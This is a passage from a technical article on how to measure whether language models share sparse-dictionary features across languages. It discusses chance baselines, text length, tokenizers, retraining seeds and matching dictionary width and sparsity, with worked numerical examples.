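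Chance levels can be similar across models. Karne repeated the experiment on the 1B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, using dictionaries of the same width and similarly low L0, and found nearly identical baselines. Differences in chance level are therefore less of a concern when comparisons use closely matched dictionaries and last-token scores. Anthropic's comparison used neither, so its two models may well have different chance levels.

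Almost any overlap looks impressive when compared with the overlap between randomly drawn features instead of between features from unrelated texts. *One Adapter Pair per Model* reports overlaps of about 0.6 between models and compares them with a random baseline of about 0.001, which is roughly the overlap expected between two random draws of 32 features from a dictionary of 16,000. Sets of features from unrelated positions in real text would probably overlap much more than random draws, because some features are common everywhere.

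The opposite problem arises when nearly every set contains nearly every available feature. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.906 between the features active in different tasks. But only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features were ever active, and each task's set combined many messages. The paper warns that this saturation may have inflated the scores, and recommends comparing them with scores for random sets of the same size and weighting features by frequency.

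The baseline texts should also have the same format as the translations. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its final answer to a problem. Many of the most consistent features responded to the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Unrelated problems in the same format would also activate these features, so the baseline would account for them. Unrelated news paragraphs might not activate them, and the response to punctuation would then be mistaken for shared reasoning.

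### Correcting for the baseline

Subtracting the baseline is only one way to correct for it. Suppose a small model scores 0.20 on translations and 0.10 on unrelated texts, while a large model scores 0.40 and 0.25. The table compares them in five ways. The fourth row assumes that every text activates 100 features.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on translations | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
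| Score minus baseline | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| (Score minus baseline) / (1 minus baseline) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Additional shared features per text | 15.2 | 17.1 | 1.1 |
| Score divided by baseline | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The raw score measures how much of the activity on two translations is common to both, whatever the cause. It is the least suitable measure of shared meaning because a model with more features for punctuation or paragraph structure gets a higher score.

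Subtracting the baseline gives the increase in overlap due to the texts being translations of each other. Chung and colleagues call this a centred coefficient, although they calculate the baseline from a formula, whereas Lindsey and colleagues measured it on unrelated paragraphs. Measuring it is safer for features because their frequencies are so unequal.

The third measure divides that increase by the largest increase possible. The large model starts from 0.25, so it can gain at most 0.75, and it gains a fifth of that. The small model gains a ninth of its possible 0.90. This adjustment assumes that a score of 1 is attainable, which it probably isn't. In Karne's experiment, even an English sentence and its English paraphrase had an average overlap of only 0.63. The English–Russian overlap of 0.39 covers 30% of the distance from the baseline of 0.13 to 1, but 52% of the distance from the baseline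 to 0.63. The overlap between paraphrases in the same language is the better reference, though it might differ between a small model and a large one.

The fourth row uses feature counts instead of scores, which removes the effect of the shrinking denominator. With 100 active features per text, the small model shares 33.3 features between translations and 18.2 between unrelated texts, while the large model shares 57.1 and 40. A common meaning therefore adds about 15 shared features in the small model and about 17 in the large one, although the large model's raw score is twice as high.

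For translations, the expected number of shared features is $\sum_i (p_i q_i + c_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that feature $i$ is active on an English and a Chinese paragraph, and $c_i$ is the covariance, across paragraphs, between its activity on the two versions (counted as 1 if active and 0 if not). The measure subtracts the expected number shared by unrelated texts, $\sum_i p_i q_i$, which leaves $\sum_i c_i$. A feature that is active on every text adds nothing to this sum, but one that is active on both versions of some paragraphs and neither version of the others adds a positive amount.

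The last row divides the overlap between translations by the overlap between unrelated texts (the baseline), and it reverses the order of the models. This ratio favours models with a low baseline. A score of 0.02 over a baseline of 0.005 would give a ratio of 4, higher than either model in the table, even though such a model would share hardly any features across languages.

No single version of the score is correct for every purpose, but readers can calculate all five if a study publishes the translation scores, the baselines and the average number of active features. A claim that the larger model shares more features is much stronger if it still holds after both subtracting the baseline and converting the scores to numbers of features.

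### Why longer texts score higher

In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers returned to their multilingual experiment and found that overlap between translations rises with the length of the text (Jermyn and Gurnee, 2025). They published the finding in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

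They considered two explanations:

1. The score mostly reflects activations that have little to do with meaning. Some may be weak or spurious, and others may track things like position in the text.
2. The model builds up a fuller representation of the text as it reads, and this representation is increasingly shared across languages.

To decide between the two explanations, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and did the same for the last sentences. Average sentence length is about the same throughout a paragraph, so under the first explanation the two scores should be similar. Under the second, the last sentences should overlap more, since the model has read more context by then. The last sentences did overlap more in most pairs.

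Jermyn and Gurnee then repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs and found the opposite pattern, with first sentences overlapping more than last sentences. They take this as further support for the second explanation. Early in a paragraph, the model has little context and may rely on general features, while later it can use features specific to the topic. Translations would share those later features, but unrelated texts would not.

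The unrelated texts considerably strengthen the argument. If last sentences scored higher because they were slightly longer or because features for late positions were active, unrelated last sentences should also have scored higher than unrelated first sentences. They scored lower, so subtracting the baseline would increase the difference between first and last sentences.

The content of the sentences could still explain part of the effect. Opening sentences often introduce a subject in a similar way, which might explain why unrelated ones overlap. Closing sentences may contain more names or details that translation preserves well. A direct test would run the last sentence of each paragraph through the model twice, once after the rest of the paragraph and once alone. If translations overlap more when the preceding text is included, the context must be the cause, because the sentence is the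 same.

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) provides some independent evidence that models build up richer representations over the course of a text. It estimated the dimensionality of the representations in three Pythia models, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary between sentences. Dimensionality increased as the sentences grew from 5 to 17 words. So did the difference between coherent and shuffled sentences, which suggests that the models were using more than the individual words. However, these texts are short, and Jermyn and Gurnee already thought it almost certain that representations develop over the first few tokens. They needed to explain an increase over much longer stretches. The Pythia experiment also did not compare languages.

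A bigger gap in the argument is that both explanations can be true. Comparing sentences of equal length removes the effect of length, so it can show that context matters but not how much of the original trend is due to context. Some increase with length is almost inevitable when a feature counts as active anywhere in the text. If a feature has probability $r$ of being active on any one token, and tokens are independent, its probability of being active somewhere in $n$ tokens is

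$$p(n) = 1 - (1-r)^n$$

A feature with $r$ = 0.001 has a 2% chance of being active somewhere in a text of 20 tokens and an 18% chance in one of 200. If every feature were like this, the overlap expected by chance would rise from 0.01 to 0.10. Real features tend to be active on several neighbouring tokens, which slows the increase but does not stop it. Plotting the overlap of unrelated paragraphs against their length would show the size of this effect, and the difference between that curve and the one for translations would be the part of the overlap that depends on meaning.

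The length of the test paragraphs can therefore affect a comparison between model sizes. If a larger model uses context better, its overlap should increase faster with length, so the difference between the models might be small for single sentences and large for long paragraphs. That difference would be real, but a figure such as "twice as much" would apply only to texts of about the length tested.

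### When the same text has a different number of tokens

Length here means the number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. With the Gemma tokenizer, the same sentences in Karne's data averaged 26 tokens in English, 36 in Russian, 45 in Serbian written in Cyrillic and about 40 in Serbian written in the Latin alphabet.

Suppose two models are given the same pair of paragraphs, one in English and one in Chinese. The first model's tokenizer splits each paragraph into 100 tokens. The second model's tokenizer splits the English into 100 tokens and the Chinese into 200. If every feature again has a 0.001 probability of being active on each token, it is active somewhere in a 100-token text with probability 0.095 and in a 200-token text with probability 0.181. The chance level is then 0.050 for the first model and 0.067 for the second. The second model's Chinese set is also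 nearly twice as large as its English set, which lowers the highest possible score from 1 to about 0.52.

The tokenizer has raised the baseline and lowered the ceiling. A baseline measured on unrelated paragraphs would reflect only the first change, so subtracting that baseline would still leave the second model at a disadvantage unrelated to how it represents meaning. The example exaggerates the effect if the extra tokens are mostly word fragments, because a feature for the whole word may be active only once the word is complete. But fragments can also activate features for particular spellings, which add to the denominator without being shared.

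Karne tested whether token counts affected the overlap between the two alphabets of Serbian. The Cyrillic version of a sentence had 5.4 more tokens on average, and sentences with a bigger difference had slightly lower overlap (a correlation of −0.17). The difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in the scores. But Karne used features active on the last token, and a longer text has no additional chances to activate those. The result is good evidence that last-token scores are not very sensitive to token counts, but we can infer little from it about scores that count features active anywhere in the text.

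Researchers who want to keep the whole text could draw the same number of tokens at random from each version before counting features. This would give features a more equal chance of activating in each version, though it might miss the only token that activates an important feature. They could also compare features only at the ends of sentences, which correspond across languages and tokenizers. Neither method removes the tokenizer's effect on the model, which learned its features from differently divided text. Separating that effect from the effect of size requires models trained with the same tokenizer, or experiments that change only the tokenizer.

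## How much a dictionary changes when it is retrained

Researchers usually set a dictionary's starting weights at random, using a number called the seed to fix the random draw. Two dictionaries trained on the same model and text but with different seeds can learn quite different features. The overlap between languages might then differ too, although the model is the same.

### Why the seed matters

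A dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations well with few active features, and many different dictionaries do this about equally well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the effect of the seed to these many local optima, solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. The starting weights influence which optimum a run reaches.

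Suppose a model represents a group of related words as directions in a plane, spread evenly around a circle. The dictionary has twelve features for these words, and only one can be active on each word. The best arrangement spaces the features 30° apart, but it doesn't matter where the first one goes. One training run might place them at 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, and another at 15°, 45°, 75° and so on. On average, both fit the words equally well.

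Now suppose an English word lies at 20° and its French translation at 40°. In the first dictionary, the feature at 30° is the closest to both, so the two words share it. In the second, the English word activates the feature at 15° and the French word activates the one at 45°, so they share no features.

Under some conditions, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly have the same features, apart from their order and scale. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that shows this for data in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most $k$ features. Different combinations of $k$ features must always give different activations, and the data must include enough of these combinations. In a test on artificial data with 16 known features, TopK dictionaries of the right width recovered the features almost perfectly. Real dictionaries don't meet these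 conditions, because they leave some reconstruction error and nobody knows how many features a language model has.

### How many features come back

Researchers first have to pair up the features of two dictionaries, because feature 17 in one has no particular relation to feature 17 in the other. They compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

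Paulo and Belrose paired each feature with exactly one in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a feature as matched if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 30% of features matched between two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% matched between dictionaries of about 33,000 features. Paulo and Belrose then trained more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

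Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses some meaningful features that another run would have found.

Wider dictionaries generally had lower matching rates, so the low figure for Llama may be due to the dictionary's width as well as the model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five runs of a dictionary with only 15 features had an average matching rate of 93.3%.

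### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears when a dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

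On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The stable features contributed most to reconstructing GPT-2's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features and measured how well the rest reconstructed the activations. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activations.

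Unstable features often respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran". Stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and it used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones. There are many exceptions, including stable features that respond to letter patterns.

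Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy a similar region of the model's activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The seed can therefore change how a dictionary divides up a region without changing the region. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

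The overlap score can change when a dictionary is retrained, even if the same region recurs, because the score counts individual features. In the two-word example, both dictionaries cover the same plane, but only one has a feature that the words share.

### ReLU and TopK dictionaries

How often features match also depends on the type of dictionary. A ReLU dictionary sets negative values to zero and penalises the total size of the activations. Paulo and Belrose found that features matched more often between ReLU dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues had already found similar features in two ReLU dictionaries trained on GPT-2 with different seeds.

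Gerasimov and colleagues agree, but their results show that the extra stability has a drawback. The table compares three types of dictionary with similar numbers of active features. The type in the middle row uses a learned threshold for each feature, as the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries do.

| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
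| Learned thresholds | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most reproducible, but it also captures the least of the model's activity.

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which type is more consistent. Their TopK dictionaries, trained on a language model's activations, had an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. This is an average over all pairs of features, so it isn't comparable with a percentage of features above a cut-off. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) leave the disagreement open in *Ablating Archetypes*, but mention a possible reason suggested by Paulo and Belrose, which is that dictionaries differ in how many dead features (features that are almost never active) they have. Dead features learn little from the data, so counting them may make two dictionaries look less alike.

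Brzozowski and Chung also show that dictionaries can look reproducible just because their training runs share a starting point. They studied the archetypal SAE, which builds each feature from representative data points. Its developers had reported unusually stable features, but their runs all began with the same decoder directions. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start, the archetypal dictionaries differed more from one another than ordinary TopK dictionaries did. A test of seed dependence is therefore informative only if the runs start from different initializations.

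All of these studies used SAEs. They do not show how much a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of dictionary in Anthropic's comparison, would change.

### Different features, same proportion?

The overlap score compares languages within one dictionary, so a matching rate of 30% between runs doesn't rule out comparisons between models. A retrained dictionary can contain different features, as long as the proportion shared across languages stays about the same.

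Two runs can get the same score even if none of their features match. For example, if 100 features in one run are active on an English paragraph or its Chinese translation, and 25 of them are active on both, the score is 0.25. A second run could have 100 different features, again with 25 active on both, and the score would still be 0.25.

The score can also change when nearly all the features match. Suppose 95 of the 100 features are the same in both runs, and 20 of these are active on both texts. If the remaining five are active on both texts in the first run but on only one text in the second run, the score falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

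Even matched features can behave differently. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so the two dictionaries in the circle example would count as fully matched even though the words share a feature in only one of them.

There are reasons to expect the proportion to be steadier than the features themselves. It combines many features, so some of the differences should cancel out. Frequent features also tend to come back more often, and they affect the score on more paragraphs. (Paulo and Belrose did find a fair number of frequent features that matched nothing, so this is only a tendency.)

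In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features with different seeds on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. Only 54.5% of the features matched between the two dictionaries. But the proportion of each dictionary's features that had a match in every larger dictionary they had trained was almost identical, at 48.5% and 48.8%.

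This shows that a proportion can be reproducible even when many individual features are not. However, the proportion did not measure sharing across languages, and two runs give only a rough idea of how much it varies. Both dictionaries were also compared with the same set of larger ones, which may have made their results more alike.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a cross-language overlap score varies when researchers retrain the dictionary. The variation could be small enough to ignore, or larger than the reported differences between models.

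### Unstable features can also bias the score

Averaging the score over enough dictionaries would remove random variation from the seed. Unstable features could still bias the average, because each run finds different ones but they tend to be of the same kind, so they could shift the score in the same direction every time.

A feature for words containing "cran" is likely to be active on English text and inactive on Chinese, which lowers the score. Suppose two models each have 80 stable features active on an English paragraph and 80 on its Chinese translation, with 40 in common. Each model would score 40/120, or 0.33, from these features alone. If one model's dictionary adds five unstable features to each text and the other's adds 20, none of them shared between the two texts, the scores fall to 40/130, or 0.31, and 40/160, or 0.25. Retraining both dictionaries many times would reproduce this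 difference.

The bias may not always lower the score. Some unstable features respond to punctuation, which can appear in both versions of a text, and English and French share many letter patterns. The effect could therefore differ between language pairs.

The effect of retraining is probably small on a single token. The frequencies Gerasimov and colleagues report imply that only about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical GPT-2 token are unstable. The effect could be larger if a feature is counted when it is active anywhere in a paragraph, because a rare feature then needs to be active on only one token to be included.

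The proportion of unstable features also varies between models and layers. With dictionaries of 16,384 features, it fell from 22% in an early layer of GPT-2 to 3% in a late one. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, it was between 0.5% and 4% in the tested layers. The two models differ in much more than size, so this isn't evidence that larger models have fewer unstable features. But if larger models in the same family did, their overlap scores could rise for that reason alone. To check, researchers could calculate the score with and without the unstable features. They would first need to know whether these features are specific to one language in a multilingual model, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not test.

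### One dictionary gives no error bar

Most studies of sharing across languages use one dictionary for each model and layer, and average the score over many texts. If $D$ is the number of dictionaries trained with different seeds and $N$ is the number of texts, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{S}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{N}$$

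Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread between dictionaries and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ is the spread between texts. Using more texts shrinks the second term but not the first, which can't be estimated from a single dictionary. An error bar based on a thousand paragraphs can therefore be very narrow and still leave out the variation due to dictionary training.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compares two sizes of the Qwen3 model, using one ordinary dictionary for each layer tested. When the models solved the same maths problem in two languages, the languages shared an average of 27% of active features in the 1.7B model and 28% in the 4B model. In the deepest layer tested, the smaller model shared 62% and the larger one 51%. The paper gives confidence intervals for how often a new training method beats the ordinary one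 across layers, but they don't measure how much the results would change with retraining. The 11-point difference might reflect the models, or it might disappear if the dictionaries were retrained with another seed.

Using the same seed for both models would not solve this. Their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so the same seed doesn't give the two dictionaries equivalent starting points, and chance effects in one run need not appear in the other.

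A difference between two models' scores means less when scores vary more from seed to seed. In the invented example below, a small model first scores 0.20 and a large one 0.26. The researchers then train four more dictionaries for each model, and the table shows two possible results.

| | Model | Scores from five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | Small | 0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.19, 0.23 | 0.21 |
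| | Large | 0.26, 0.27, 0.25, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Wide spread | Small | 0.20, 0.28, 0.17, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.24 |
| | Large | 0.26, 0.19, 0.31, 0.22, 0.27 | 0.25 |

With the narrow spread, every dictionary for the large model scores higher than every dictionary for the small one. The difference between the averages is 0.05, about five times its standard error, so variation between seeds is very unlikely to explain it.

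With the wide spread, the averages differ by only 0.01, about a third of the standard error. The original difference of 0.06 was mostly due to chance. Another pair of single runs could have given 0.31 for the large model and 0.17 for the small one, or 0.19 for the large model and 0.30 for the small one.

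## Matching dictionary size and sparsity across models

A dictionary's width, L0 and training text all influence whether it has one feature for a concept in both English and Chinese or a separate feature for each language, and averaging over several seeds cannot remove these effects. Researchers comparing two models have to choose these settings for both, and settings that suit the small model may not suit the large one.

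### Feature splitting

When a broad feature splits in a wider dictionary, the narrower features can fit the activations more closely, so training can favour them even when they don't correspond to anything distinct in the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an extreme example, a distribution of activations for which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features gets a better training loss than the best possible dictionary of two features.

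Suppose the same 100 features are active on an English paragraph and its Chinese translation, so the overlap score is 1. Researchers then train a wider dictionary on the same model, and 40 of the features each split into an English version and a Chinese version. Each paragraph still activates 100 features, but only 60 are shared, out of 140 that are active on at least one paragraph. The score falls to 60/140, or 0.43, although the model is unchanged.

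Features can also split by subject. If a feature for animals splits into one for birds and one for fish, a paragraph about birds activates the bird feature in both languages. If all 40 features split this way, the two versions of the paragraph still activate the same features, so the score stays at 1.

But splitting by subject lowers the baseline. Before the split, a paragraph about birds and an unrelated one about fish shared the animal feature. Afterward, they share neither the bird feature nor the fish feature. Suppose unrelated paragraphs shared 40 of the 100 features each has before the split and 20 after it. The baseline falls from 40/160, or 0.25, to 20/180, or 0.11. Once the baseline is subtracted, the wider dictionary appears to show more sharing (0.89 instead of 0.75). A change in width can therefore raise or lower the result, depending on which features split and how.

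### Sparsity and absorption

A low L0 encourages splitting features by language. Suppose a model represents 1,000 concepts in ten languages, with one concept and one language on each token. A dictionary of 1,010 features could have one feature for each concept and one for each language, with two active on each token. A dictionary of 10,000 features could instead have one for each combination, such as "large, in Chinese", with only one active on each token.

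Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. If a text contains 50 of the concepts, its overlap with its translation is 50/52, or 0.96, under the first dictionary and 0 under the second. The sparsity penalty favours the second, but a dictionary can take that form only if it is wide enough.

Sparsity also encourages feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature covers them instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is not active on "short".

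*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption in a simple case. In that case, a specific feature ("short") occurs only together with a general one ("starts with S"), so the word "short" activates both at first. The proof gradually adds the general feature's direction to the specific feature's direction and reduces the general feature's activation on that word. Reconstruction stays perfect while the sparsity penalty falls, until "short" activates only the specific feature. The proof covers one simplified family of dictionaries, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such an argument does not establish that the best dictionary overall would show absorption. The survey does report absorption in trained dictionaries, at average rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

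Absorption lowers the overlap score if it happens more in one language than in another. Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 general features, and its Chinese translation activates the same 100 plus 20 features for particular Chinese words. The score is 100/120, or 0.83. If each of those 20 word features absorbs a different general feature, the translation activates only 80 general features, and the score falls to 80/120, or 0.67.

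According to the same survey, narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem of merging distinct features, and they merge more as they get narrower. If a model has separate features for a French idiom and a Chinese one, a narrow dictionary might represent both with a single feature, which would count as shared. A dictionary that is too narrow for its model can therefore overstate sharing, while one that is too wide can hide it.

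### The text a dictionary learns from

A dictionary can only learn features that occur in its training text. Suppose a model has 60 features that are active on both an English paragraph and its French translation, 40 that are active only on the English and 40 only on the French. A dictionary trained on both languages might find all 140 and give a score of 60/140, or 0.43. One trained almost entirely on English might never learn the 40 French-only features, which would raise the score to 60/100, or 0.60.

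Real dictionaries behave oddly on text unlike their training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* applied an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, to other kinds of text. The further the text was from OpenWebText in meaning, the more often the SAE's features were active in combinations that an optimal dictionary would avoid. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loan words was active almost everywhere, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was active. A feature that picks out a few unusual words in English text is closer to a marker of the language in French text.

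McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 dictionaries on text from the same distribution as the models' own pretraining data. This is sensible for comparing sizes because every dictionary gets roughly the same mix of languages. But a language that is rare in the model's training data is then equally rare in the dictionary's, so if it has few features of its own, the cause could be either the model's training or the dictionary's.

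### Larger models need wider dictionaries

The best evidence on how dictionary width should grow with model size comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). They trained TopK dictionaries on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size, all with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The error also fell more slowly as width increased in the larger models.

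That second finding makes the gap grow as the target gets stricter. Suppose the error is proportional to $n^{-0.20}$ in a small model and $n^{-0.15}$ in a large one, where $n$ is the dictionary's width. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many features in the small model and about 100 times as many in the large one.

For GPT-4 itself, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error from both width and L0. For an L0 of 32, it works out to approximately

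$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. A dictionary of 131,000 features has a predicted error of 0.42, and one of 16 million features has 0.30. The constant term means that no dictionary with 32 active features per token would get below 0.20, however wide it was. Increasing L0 is more efficient. At a width of 131,000, doubling L0 to 64 reduces the predicted error about as much as quadrupling the width.

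The higher error of Anthropic's wider dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the same pattern, although the sizes of Anthropic's two models are unknown.

In this formula, width and L0 together determine the error for a given model and training method. If a larger model has a higher error at the same width and L0, researchers can match the two models on any two of these quantities but not on all three.

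### Five ways to match dictionaries

The table lists five rules for making dictionaries comparable. The last column gives the more likely direction of bias, but most of the rules could also produce the opposite bias.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it lets vary | Likely effect on a trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | Number of features | How finely the features divide up each model's activity | Exaggerates it, if the larger model's features are broader |
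| Equal width per activation dimension | Features per number in the activation list | Total width and error | Exaggerates it if the model's concepts outnumber the added features, and hides it if they don't |
| Equal L0 | Average number of active features per token | Share of the model's activity that those features capture | Exaggerates it, if the larger model's weaker features are mostly language-specific |
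| Equal reconstruction error | Share of activity that the dictionary misses | Width, L0 or both | Hides it, if the wider dictionary splits more features by language |
| Equal training tokens | Amount of training text | How close each dictionary is to finishing its training | Exaggerates it, if the larger model's dictionary has not yet learned rare features |

**Equal width** gives both models the same number of features, but this can bias the comparison because the models' activations differ in size. The 270M version of Gemma 3 has 640 numbers in its activation vector, and the 27B version has 5,376. A dictionary of 65,536 features therefore has about 102 features per number for the smallest model and 12 for the largest. If the larger model also represents more concepts, its dictionary merges more of them and splits fewer by language, which would make the larger model appear to share more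 features across languages.

The invented scores below show how much the result can depend on this choice.

| Dictionary width | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 64,000 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 256,000 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.31 |

When the dictionaries are equally wide, the large model always scores 0.06 or 0.07 higher. But if the large model needs a dictionary four times as wide to describe its activity equally well, the fair comparison is between 0.40 and 0.41, or between 0.34 and 0.36, and the difference nearly disappears. If it needs one 16 times as wide, the small model scores higher.

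**Equal width per activation dimension** reduces this problem, and Antoun and colleagues used it for the Gaperon models. It assumes that the number of concepts in a model grows in proportion to its number of activation dimensions, which superposition makes doubtful.

Equal L0 keeps chance overlap closer between the models, but equal averages can conceal large differences between languages. Cohere Labs Community's *Inside Tiny Aya* describes SAEs for Tiny Aya, a model built for more than 70 languages. In one layer, the average token activated about 143 features in English, 645 in Irish and 90 in Gujarati. Even without the outliers, Irish and Welsh, L0 differed between languages by a factor of about 2.4, which tokenization did not fully explain. Two sets of 143 and 645 features can have an overlap of at most about 0.22. If this imbalance changed with model size, the overlap score would change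 even with the same average L0, so researchers should report L0 separately for each language. A TopK dictionary avoids the imbalance on single tokens because it activates the same number of features on every token.

Published dictionaries may also match only roughly. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to one set of the Gemma 3 dictionaries, gives L0 as a range of 10 to 20 for "small", 30 to 60 for "medium" and 60 to 150 for "large", so the L0 of two "medium" dictionaries could differ by a factor of two. The file that accompanies each dictionary gives the exact value.

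**Equal reconstruction error** is the most direct way to make two dictionaries equally complete, but it requires the larger model's dictionary to be wider, have a higher L0, or both. Extra width may split shared features by language, and a higher L0 can increase chance overlap. The error should also match within each language. Depending on the mix of text, a dictionary with 10% error on English and 40% on Chinese might have the same average error as one with 20% on both, but it would miss far more of what the model does with Chinese.

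Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful features, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model's structure. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Matching dictionaries on how well the model predicts text after this replacement would give more weight to activity that affects the model's output.

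**Equal training tokens** make a fair comparison only if both dictionaries have finished learning. For GPT-4, the number of tokens a dictionary needed grew approximately as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary eight times as wide needs almost four times as many. Gao and colleagues also found that up to 90% of features could end up dead without precautions, though only 7% did in their largest dictionary. Two dictionaries of the same nominal width can therefore have very different numbers of working features, so it is better to compare the working ones.

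Researchers can measure overlap at several widths and L0s for each model instead of picking one rule, then check whether the large model scores higher under every reasonable pairing of the dictionaries. The Gemma 3 dictionaries come in enough widths and L0s to do this without training new ones. McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for one of the combinations, so researchers could also estimate seed variation.

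### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne's comparison of English, Russian and Serbian sentences is the most detailed study of overlap using the Gemma 3 dictionaries. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change how a sentence looks without changing its wording or meaning.

Karne's 300 sentences came from news, textbooks and travel guides, and each appeared in four versions (English, Russian and the two forms of Serbian). Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases and 91% of the Russian unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

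This design makes it possible to change one property at a time. The scores are averages over all 62 layers of the 27B model.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
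| All of these and meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 |

Changing the alphabet had less effect than rewording a sentence in English. Serbian and Russian are closely related, so 0.50 is probably higher than the score would be for two distantly related languages with the same alphabet.

The dictionaries had 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20, which is small and sparse for the largest Gemma 3 model. Google generally recommends wider dictionaries with a medium L0. Small dictionaries can merge distinct features, which could have inflated the scores. Karne repeated the analysis with dictionaries of about 262,000 features and with a higher L0, and the overall pattern held. It also held in Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from a different project.

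These checks support the conclusion that translations share many more features than unrelated texts do. They are less informative about the effect of model size, because Karne varied the dictionary width and L0 only for the 27B model. The difference between two model sizes could shrink or grow with width even if translations scored higher than unrelated sentences at every width.

### Does overlap rise with size in Gemma 3?

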